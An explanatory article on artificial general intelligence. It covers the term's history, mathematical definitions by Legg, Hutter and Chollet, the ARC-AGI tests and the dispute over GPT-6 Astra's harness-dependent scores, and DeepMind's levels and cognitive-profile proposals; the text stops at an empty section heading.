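# Artificial general intelligence: what the term means, whether it implies the automation of all information work, and whether it is a coherent goal

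## What is artificial general intelligence, and where does the term come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is commonly defined as a hypothetical AI system that matches or exceeds people across the vast majority of cognitive tasks, according to METR's *AGI*. A single system could draft a contract, debug a program, plan a journey and learn a subject that nobody had prepared it for. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, adds that definitions vary. Some people require the system to match an unskilled adult and others an expert, and they disagree about whether physical work counts.

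Whether AGI exists yet can depend on the definition. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or was imminent with its new model, Astra. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, points out that machines achieved AGI several years ago by some older definitions, but still lack essential faculties by others.

### Narrow and general AI

Narrow AI means a system built for one task or a small family of tasks. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could do nothing except play chess. For decades, most progress in AI was in narrow systems. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* lists medical diagnostics, forecasting and driving alongside chess, and notes that such systems show intelligence only within their own domains.

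A large language model, the kind of program that runs ChatGPT, is much closer to the general end. Its developers first train it on a single task, predicting the next word in a passage of text. Doing that well takes grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, and the resulting program will try to translate text, answer legal questions or write code without anyone rebuilding it for each task.

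Generality is the range of tasks a system can handle, and performance is how well it does each one, usually compared with some group of people. Musser illustrates the difference with pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Researchers at Google DeepMind used the same distinction to build a rating scheme in 2023. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, they rated narrow and general systems on a performance scale that runs up to "Superhuman", and they put ChatGPT near the bottom of the scale for general systems, level with an unskilled person or slightly better.

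Much of the argument about AGI comes from failing to separate the range of tasks a system attempts from how well it does them. Two people can agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because one counts its willingness to attempt any task as enough and the other objects that it does half of them badly.

People who test such systems often use four more terms. A model is the program that training produces, a very large set of numbers that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. An agent is a model that works in a loop, taking an action, checking the result and choosing the next action, so that it can do jobs with many steps. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions.

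The harness can change the score, so a benchmark result describes a model together with its harness. A score also doesn't always mean the same thing for a machine as for a person. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that popular tests such as the bar exam fail to distinguish a system that repeats its training data from one that has learned flexibly. A machine that passes the bar may not be able to do the many related things that a person who passes probably can.

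### An old aim and a newer name

AI research aimed from the start to build machines with the whole range of human intelligence. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for ten men and two months to work on the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines that would use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for people, and improve themselves. They wrote that the computers of the day might be too slow and have too little memory, but that the bigger obstacle was that nobody knew how to write the programs.

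This confidence lasted for some time. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes a speech by the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, in which Simon said the world now had "machines that think, that learn, and that create" and that their abilities would increase rapidly. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, who had helped propose the Dartmouth workshop, expected that machines would soon be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics.

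McCarthy and colleagues used the term "artificial intelligence" in their proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop. "Artificial general intelligence" appears nowhere in the text that *AI Magazine* reprinted in 2006, presumably because they had nothing narrower in mind and saw no need for the extra word. Some accounts still date "AGI" to 1956, including Envisioning's *Allen Newell*, a page from an online glossary.

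An older competing term, "strong AI", comes from philosophy and concerns minds rather than abilities. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, used "weak AI" for the view that computers are powerful tools for studying the mind, and "strong AI" for the view that a computer with the right program really is a mind and literally understands things. He did not object to the weak view, but he argued against the strong one with a thought experiment now known as the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. People outside send in questions in Chinese. By following the rules, he sends back answers indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he understands none of it. Searle argued that a computer handles its symbols in the same way, so running a program cannot be enough for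 understanding.

Searle assumes that the answers are perfect, so his argument sets no limit on what a machine can do. On his view, a machine could match people at every task and still have no mind. Someone can therefore expect AGI and reject strong AI without contradiction.

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Gubrud (1997), *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper written for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud warned that self-replicating factories and fully automated military production could set off an unstable arms race. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as AI systems that are at least as complex and fast as the human brain, can learn general knowledge and reason with it, and could do the work of a human mind in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". This definition was already based on the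 work a machine could take over. The systems did not have to resemble the brain or be conscious, as long as they could replace human brains in tasks such as running a mine, piloting an airplane or planning a battle.

Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's use of the term, and a second group later came up with it independently. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to powerful, broadly capable AI. Their working title was "Real AI", which he knew would annoy everyone working on other kinds of AI. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had worked for him and later cofounded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only later. He dates the book to 2005, while IBM gives 2007 as the year he popularized the term.

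The inventor Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for roughly what Goertzel had in mind. Goertzel and Pennachin rejected that term partly because Searle had given it another meaning, and partly because calling systems like Deep Blue "weak AI" seemed needlessly insulting to the people who built them. Goertzel did not love the phrase they used instead, "artificial general intelligence", which also echoed the "g factor", psychologists' name for whatever IQ tests are supposed to measure.

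The term also helped bring researchers together. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Goertzel said that one of his main goals had been to make it easier to attract money and collaborators to his own projects. He and Bruce Klein, a futurist who wanted AGI to extend human life, organized a first workshop in Bethesda in 2006, and a full conference followed in Memphis in 2008. There Goertzel found many researchers who had kept quiet about their interest in general intelligence because they feared for their reputations.

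Researchers outside the group give different accounts of the term. Mitchell sees it as an attempt to recover the field's original goal after projects such as Deep Blue had narrowed it. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time and now teaches ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Germany, told Scientific American that the term was "a pejorative" that divided the field into people doing meaningful work and everyone else. She added that much of the supposedly lesser work, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped advance machine intelligence. Both accounts are plausible, and Goertzel's first choice of title somewhat supports Bryson's.

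Companies then adopted the term. OpenAI made AGI the center of its mission in a charter, which The Next Web covered in April 2018 in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines*. The charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's newer *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) keeps the mission but does not define AGI. METR lists Google DeepMind, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek among the others that have declared that they intend to build AGI.

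Earlier ideas of general machine intelligence included physical tasks. Minsky's machine was supposed to be able to grease a car, and a popular test, often attributed to the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak, is whether a machine could walk into a stranger's house and make coffee. Robots continued to struggle with tasks such as opening doors and doing laundry. According to Mitchell, common definitions then dropped physical tasks and were limited first to cognitive tasks in general and later to whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. That change is a large part of why discussions of AGI now turn so quickly to office work.

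### Superintelligence, transformative AI and consciousness

Superintelligence means a machine far better than the best people in nearly every field. Goertzel and the other early users of "AGI" expected AGI to lead to superintelligence, since they saw no reason for progress to stop at the human level, which he calls "an arbitrary point". Many writers now treat the two as the same thing. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the website of the US Marine Corps University, defines "Superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence" as an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in all relevant domains, and gives "strong AI" as another name for it. This usage leaves no term for a machine that is only as capable as a person.

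Transformative AI is defined by its effects, and METR describes it as a concept that emphasizes change in society on the scale of the industrial revolution. A system that only designed new materials might bring about such a change without being general. An AGI might change little if it cost too much to run or if governments prevented its use.

Whether a machine is conscious is a separate question from whether it has general intelligence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complained to Musser that many people who now speak of AGI are really asking whether a machine has a soul or is conscious. Neither METR's common definition nor OpenAI's charter requires consciousness, and Gubrud wrote in 1997 that it was not necessary. A machine might also be conscious but quite limited in ability, as many animals presumably are.

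### Three families of definition, two disputes

Describing AGI as "about as broad as a person" is imprecise, and attempts to define it more precisely fall into three groups. Mathematical definitions rate any agent, human or machine, by how well it would do across an enormous range of possible problems. Definitions based on human abilities test a machine for reasoning, memory, learning and other abilities of the human mind. Definitions based on paid work, of which OpenAI's is the best known, use the jobs a machine could do as the test.

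The families of definitions overlap in practice. METR reports the common definition, which is based on cognitive tasks, but adopts a working definition based on work. Under that definition, AGI is AI that automates nearly everything people do without physical labor, does it as well as an expert, and can carry out difficult projects over several months.

METR's wording nearly assumes that AGI would automate all information work, meaning all work whose inputs and outputs can pass through a computer. Whether it would is one of the two main disputes about AGI. A machine that can do whatever a person can do at a keyboard can do keyboard jobs, but employers also care what it costs and who answers for its mistakes. Also, "most" or "the vast majority" of tasks is not all of them.

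The other dispute is whether the concept is coherent. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist in machines or in people, because different problems call for different abilities and some of those abilities work against each other. Young children, for example, learn fast but plan badly. Goertzel partly agrees. He calls the word "general" problematic because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others, but he maintains that some systems are still more general than others.

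## Can general intelligence be defined mathematically?

Goertzel's view that some systems are more general than others is hard to test without a scale, and researchers have worked out two in mathematical detail. Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter rate an agent by how much it achieves across every problem that a computer could pose. François Chollet, who proposed his scale while a software engineer at Google, rates a system by how little practice and built-in knowledge it needs to learn something new. Nobody can calculate an exact score on either scale, but Chollet's led to ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests whose scores AI companies now quote when they launch a model.

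### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and looked for common features. They concluded that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then expressed each part of that definition mathematically.

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program, an animal or a person. An environment is whatever responds to those actions. At each step the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. Legg and Hutter give the example of a game in which somebody tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses how many heads will come up. A correct guess wins both coins. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the money is the reward. If the coins are fair,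 the best plan is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a good player notices after a few rounds and changes the guess.

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would work equally well for a rat or for a machine that knows no language, so they used rewards instead of instructions, just as experimenters reward a rat with food because they can't explain a maze to it. They measure an agent's success in an environment by the total reward it can expect to collect there. They admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so this total always lies between 0 and 1.

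Legg and Hutter took "wide range" to mean every environment that a computer program can simulate, including those with an element of chance, because this was the widest range they could justify. There are infinitely many such environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simpler ones, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests also reward this preference. People asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a polynomial can produce the same four numbers and then 58.

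The simple guess can be wrong. In another of their examples, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and hands one over each time the player says "yes", but he will shoot the player at the thirteenth "yes". Saying "yes" is still the intelligent choice for a player who doesn't know this. Averaging over many environments favors choices that usually work over lucky ones.

They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given thing. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A trillion random coin flips have high complexity, since almost no such string has a description much shorter than itself. The complexity of an environment is the length of the shortest program that simulates it, and every extra bit halves the environment's weight. The full definition is

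$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is an environment and $E$ is the set of allowed environments. $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, and the environment's weight is $2^{-K(\mu)}$. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. The result, $\Upsilon$ (the Greek letter upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

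A small example with invented numbers shows how the sum works. Suppose only three environments exist. In the first, the same one of two buttons always gives a reward. In the second, the agent earns a reward whenever it presses a different button from the one it pressed last. The third is chess. Their complexities are 2, 3 and 10 bits, though real complexities would be much larger. One agent is a chess program that collects all the reward in chess and very little elsewhere. The other is a simple learner that remembers its recent actions and repeats whatever earned a reward, but cannot play chess.

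| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Chess program's reward | Reward × weight | Learner's reward | Reward × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One button pays | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.9 | 0.225 |
| Alternating pays | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.0125 | 0.8 | 0.100 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1024 | 1.0 | 0.001 | 0.0 | 0.000 |
| **Universal intelligence** | | | | **0.038** | | **0.325** |

The learner scores more than eight times as much as the chess program, even though the chess program is perfect at the hardest of the three. Legg and Hutter give Deep Blue a very low score for the same reason. The No Free Lunch theorem does not apply to the measure, because the theorem holds that no method beats another when every possible problem counts the same, and here the weights are unequal.

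Legg and Hutter check that the formula ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random ranks near the bottom. One that keeps a table of which actions earned rewards does better, one that also remembers earlier steps does better again, and so does one that plans two steps ahead. The highest-ranked agent is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined a few years earlier and that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen so far, gives the simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

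Legg and Hutter could not say where people belong on this scale. A person should spot the pattern in a very simple environment, but much of the human brain is specialized for handling the human senses, and they suspected that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms. This makes it hard to use the formula to define AGI, because the common definition sets the threshold at human ability and nobody knows what score a person would get.

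### Why nobody can calculate the score

The formula requires the length of the shortest program for each environment, which no procedure can find in general. Any program that simulates an environment sets an upper limit on that length. Confirming that no shorter program does the same job would require running all the shorter ones, and some of those never stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. A longer search can improve the estimate, but the searcher can't tell when it has reached the true value. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore call the measure "only asymptotically computable" and accept that building a practical test from it is not easy.

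Legg and Hutter anticipated this objection and answered it by distinguishing a definition from a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant pattern, although nobody can check for every possible pattern. If they defined randomness as passing a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a sequence that passed them all but had an obvious pattern. Legg and Hutter argue that it is better to have a clean definition and imperfect tests for it. This seems right if the definition picks out a single quantity, which it may not.

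The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter measure length on a reference machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. Switching to a different reference machine changes an object's complexity by at most the length of a program that translates between the two. This constant is harmless for many purposes, but complexity is an exponent in this formula, so a translator of only 8 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 256.

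Suppose that, in the invented example, a different reference machine encodes chess in 2 bits and the game with one paying button in 10, while the alternating game still takes 3. The chess program then scores 0.263 and the learner 0.101, which reverses their order even though neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter knew that the ranking could shift in this way. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as everyone used simple reference machines. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large it can get, using a slightly different version of the measure. Their construction starts from any strategy that a computer can follow, for example doing nothing:

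- They define an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing, and that pays zero forever once the agent does anything else.
- They choose a reference machine on which this environment has such a short program that it outweighs nearly everything else.
- On that machine, doing nothing scores as close to the maximum as anyone likes.

The same trick works against AIXI. If AIXI is built around a machine rigged in favor of a terrible strategy, it will stick to that strategy unless its prospects become very poor, and it will score close to the minimum on an ordinary machine. For agents with a limited lifetime, some machines make every strategy equally good.

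Leike and Hutter conclude that this kind of intelligence is "entirely subjective", even though Hutter is one of the measure's two inventors. They agree that the machines they use are unnatural, but excluding such machines would require a satisfactory account of what makes a machine natural, and nobody has one. One attempt tried to identify the most natural machines by how easily different machines can simulate one another, but the calculation has no stable answer. Another option is to allow only machines with a short translation to some trusted machine, but somebody would still have to choose the trusted machine.

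*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to an earlier step, the use of Occam's razor to justify the weights, though it supports relating intelligence to decisions in many environments. When one agent is better at some things and another at others, the weights determine which ranks higher. Choosing a reference machine amounts to choosing which problems matter most, and the mathematics does not determine that choice.

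### Turning the definition into a test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, tried to build a test that could score a person, an ape or a program on the same scale. Hernández-Orallo had already helped create a simpler test, the C-test, which asks for the next letter in a series such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m). It grades each question by a computable version of complexity. People's scores on it correlated highly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. Other researchers then found that fairly simple programs written for the purpose could do reasonably well on some typical IQ tests. Such questions may be a valid test of people's intelligence, but they cannot establish that a machine is generally intelligent.

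Hernández-Orallo and Dowe explain why picking environments at random according to the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula, and stopping after a fixed number of steps, would make a poor test. About 16 of the simplest environments would carry roughly 95% of the weight, so nearly the whole score would come from trivial problems. In many of those, the agent gets the same reward whatever it does. Some environments would take far too long to respond. Legg and Hutter's cap on total reward also means that an environment typically gives most of its reward early, which favors hasty agents over those that explore.

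Hernández-Orallo and Dowe replaced Kolmogorov complexity with a computable quantity. It adds the length of the environment's program to the logarithm of its slowest response time over a set number of steps, so slower environments count as more complex. They also excluded environments with dead ends by requiring that, at any point in a test, the agent can still affect its reward within a fixed number of actions.

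Rewards in the test run from −1 to 1, and every environment must be balanced, meaning that an agent acting at random averages zero. In one example, a robot faces three cells and has a button for each. One cell contains a white ball, another a black ball, and the third is empty. Pressing the button for the cell with the white ball earns +1, the black ball −1, and the empty cell 0. The white ball is in the first cell half the time, and the black ball never appears there. A robot that always presses the first button averages 1/2, one that sticks to either of the others averages −1/4, and one that presses at random averages 0. A positive average over enough rounds is therefore evidence that the agent does better than chance.

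The test also adapts to the agent taking it, since the testers may not know whether it is a very fast program or a slow animal. It begins with the simplest environments and very short time slots, perhaps a microsecond, and then lengthens the slots. The problems get more complex when the agent succeeds and simpler when it fails. The testers can stop at any moment with a rough score or continue for a more accurate one. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also guard against agents that act at random until they get lucky and then stop to protect their average. If an agent stops acting, the test gradually ignores its most recent rewards, and its score eventually falls to zero.

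These changes made it possible to run the test, and *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2011) applied it to a popular program that learns from rewards. Somebody still has to choose a reference machine or a family of environments. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe argue that this choice matters less as the number of environments and steps grows, but a test that finishes in reasonable time can include only a limited number of each.

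### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

The programs that did well at IQ questions illustrate the problem Chollet addressed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). A system may be good at a task because it learns well, because its programmers built in the knowledge it needed, or because it practiced an enormous amount. A high score doesn't show which of these is the reason, and Mitchell makes the same objection to testing machines with the bar exam. With enough hand-written rules or training data, developers can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task without making the system better at anything else.

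Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how well a system turns what it already has into skill at tasks it was not ready for. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) quotes him as calling intelligence "a process" and skill the output of that process. His full formula has many terms, but its core is roughly

$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

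Generalization difficulty is how much the test situations differ from those the system practiced on. Prior knowledge is the relevant information the system had at the start, and experience is the relevant information it took in while learning. The average covers a stated scope of tasks, so a system has no score until someone specifies the tasks.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a new card game that is equally difficult for both. Each starts with 20 units of relevant knowledge, but one needs 30 units of experience and the other needs 480. The totals are 50 and 500, so on this task the faster learner is ten times as intelligent, even though the two systems play equally well.

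Legg and Hutter's measure, unlike Chollet's, does not penalize prior knowledge. They accept that a gigantic table of precomputed answers would count as highly intelligent if it worked in enough environments, and say they "simply do not care" how it does so. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent could score well on this measure just by memorizing AIXI's first moves. A table of precomputed answers would score very poorly under Chollet's formula because it consists entirely of prior knowledge.

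Legg and Hutter considered adding efficiency to their definition but decided against it. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. This is a good reason to ignore how much computing power a system uses, but not to ignore how much experience it needs. Their measure already favors fast learners, since a slow learner misses rewards while it is learning. The two sides disagree mainly about whether knowledge that a system starts with should count against it.

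Whether to measure skill or learning efficiency depends on what the measure is for. An employer who needs a contract checked doesn't care how many contracts the system read in training, so skill is the right measure for that purpose. Efficiency matters more when the work keeps changing or training data is scarce. *On a measure of intelligence* also expresses doubt that efficient learning is all people mean by "intelligence", though it accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it.

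Nobody can calculate exact values for Chollet's formula because, like Legg and Hutter, he measures information by the length of programs. It would also be very hard to determine how much of a large language model's training data is relevant to a given task. Chollet proposed a set of puzzles that would roughly control for prior knowledge and experience, so that the score itself would reflect efficiency.

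### The ARC-AGI tests

Each puzzle in ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, shows a few pairs of small grids of colored squares, one before and one after some change. The test-taker has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. In an easy puzzle, the first grid in each pair might contain green outlines and the second the same outlines filled with yellow. The rule differs from puzzle to puzzle, so solving one should help little with the next. The rules draw only on knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as what an object is, how to count and what symmetry looks like. People and machines therefore start from similar knowledge, and they get the same few examples.

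This original set is now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2 kept the format but was designed to be harder for systems that had solved the earlier puzzles by using a lot of computing power. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of a private set of puzzles that people find easy. Such scores don't measure efficiency, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these tests, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

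ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple two-dimensional games. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores efficiency directly, by the number of actions a system needs to solve a game it has never seen. To beat the test, a system must match or exceed human efficiency on average across the private games.

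The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, took its human baseline from about 500 members of the public. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. This is a stricter standard than average human performance because it excludes people who gave up. ARC Prize says that people can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimated from the records of play that the average tester would score only 48%. Presumably at least one person solved each game, but few people solved all the games they tried.

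The best model scored about 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 when ARC Prize launched the test. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. On September 3, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory.

In the second setup, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. It now reports that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out how a game functions.

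### Why one model got two scores

OpenAI had begun to question the standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its models write private reasoning before they act, and the standard harness discarded this reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some short notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest part. OpenAI reran the public games with two changes: it kept the reasoning, and it summarized old material instead of deleting it, a method it calls compaction. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

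OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize later saw a similar effect when it tested Astra. The semi-private games in the table are separate from the public ones, so Sol's figures are not comparable with Astra's.

| Model and reasoning setting | Games | Standard harness | Reasoning kept, with compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | Semi-private | 62.7% | 98.6% |
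| GPT-6 Astra, high | Semi-private | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, none | Semi-private | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with its extra reasoning switched off but its memory intact than it did at full reasoning in the standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7% run. The article adds that the comparison most people saw, Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, used scores from different harnesses, and that The Next Web's own launch coverage had made the same mistake.

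ARC Prize defends the standard harness because the harness treats every company's model alike. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games by deciding for itself what to write down. OpenAI replies that it trains and runs its models with their reasoning retained, so a test that removes the reasoning doesn't show what customers get. Both arguments are reasonable, and ARC Prize now publishes both figures.

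The 62.7% figure is better for ranking models from different companies, but the higher one seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, since the human players kept their memories between moves. Letting the model keep its own reasoning also gives it no information about the games. Some harnesses help much more. One let Astra run its own code, and it wrote maze solvers and small software libraries for particular games. ARC Prize warns that those results describe the model and its tools together, because the human players had no such tools.

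### Why a perfect score would not prove AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It does not claim that Astra meets this definition. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a system could score close to the maximum on the test without being AGI. The test's games are short and have fixed rules, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and there is always a definite way to win. Skills such as running a business or investigating a disease have none of these features.

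The score also covers only part of Chollet's formula. ARC-AGI-3 counts experience only from the start of a game, so it ignores whatever a model learned in training. ARC Prize tries to limit the advantage of prior training by keeping most of its games from developers and requiring only basic knowledge. But it has published 25 demonstration games, and a developer could generate thousands of similar ones for training. A model that had practiced on those would need fewer actions in a new game without being any better at learning other things. Counting actions also leaves out computing power, although Chollet treated that as a separate kind of efficiency in 2019.

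*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises a related worry, that tests like these measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle rather than general intelligence. Astra's result shows that a current system can learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as people do, but it is weaker evidence about other kinds of learning. ARC Prize is now considering how its next tests might measure open-ended innovation and the ability of AI systems to improve themselves.

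## Is AGI a machine with the full range of human mental abilities?

ARC-AGI-3 compares machines with people at one kind of task, learning an unfamiliar game. Other definitions of AGI extend the comparison to everything the human mind can do. Using people as the standard avoids having to work out where they would fall on an abstract mathematical scale. But people differ greatly from one another, and psychologists have never agreed on a final list of mental abilities.

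### DeepMind's levels

*Position*, a 2023 paper usually known as "Levels of AGI", introduced Google DeepMind's rating scheme. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues reviewed nine existing definitions and concluded that a definition should concern what a machine can do, not what goes on inside it. An AGI therefore needs neither consciousness nor a humanlike way of thinking. It also doesn't have to be in use, so a system that could do a job would count even if the law barred it from that job.

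The scheme is a grid with levels of performance as rows and two columns, one for narrow systems and one for general systems. General systems handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People hired online to do small tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
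| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator Dall-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

The fourth level was originally called "Virtuoso", a name that still appears in many accounts. From the second level up, a system is compared on each task with adults who have the relevant skill. For example, its English writing is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

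A system's overall level is the highest level it meets on most tasks. In September 2023 the leading language models were Competent at writing short essays and simple programs but still Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. Morris and colleagues therefore rated them Emerging AGI.

"Levels of AGI" describes Competent AGI as the best match for most earlier definitions, and places OpenAI's definition, which requires outperforming people at most valuable work, nearer to Exceptional. One person may therefore use "AGI" to mean a system that performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, while another means one at the 99th.

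The scheme doesn't specify which tasks count or how many a system has to pass. Morris and colleagues expected the required share to be very high but below 100%, since people have gaps too. They wanted a test that people could keep adding tasks to. To show that a system has not reached a level, a critic only has to find things that people can typically do and the system can't. The levels are a useful vocabulary, but two careful people could still give the same system different ratings.

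Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use the levels but, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports, object that the levels allow a system to be only narrow or general. They propose five grades of generality instead. This seems a fair correction, because a program that handles twenty kinds of office task fits neither category well. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that there is no fixed procedure for revising the levels or choosing the tests, so both remain tied to the company that wrote the scheme.

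### Minimal AGI, full AGI and cognitive profiles

Shane Legg, who helped define the levels, later described the target more simply in a December 2025 podcast episode, Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he uses "minimal AGI" to mean an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as developing a new scientific theory or composing a symphony.

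Full AGI requires far more than minimal AGI, which resembles an ordinary capable person. No person has ever had the abilities of full AGI, since nobody is a great physicist, a great composer and outstanding in every other field. Full AGI still falls short of superintelligence, because it only has to match what some human has achieved.

In March 2026 DeepMind proposed a way to measure a system one ability at a time. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, whose co-authors include Legg and Morris, divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic:

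- perception
- generation, meaning the production of speech, text or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which is knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

Testers would give a system many tasks for each faculty, preferably private ones that it could not have seen in training. A large sample of people would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The system's result for each faculty would be the percentage of those people it outperforms, and the ten results would make up its cognitive profile.

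Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles. A system below the human median in even one of the ten faculties has a significant weakness and will probably struggle in some real situations. A system above the median in all ten should do well in many situations. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues would want further checks before concluding anything from that.

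All three profiles are hypothetical. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good tests for other faculties are public, so a model may have trained on the answers. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition to build better tests.

### Ten domains from human intelligence testing

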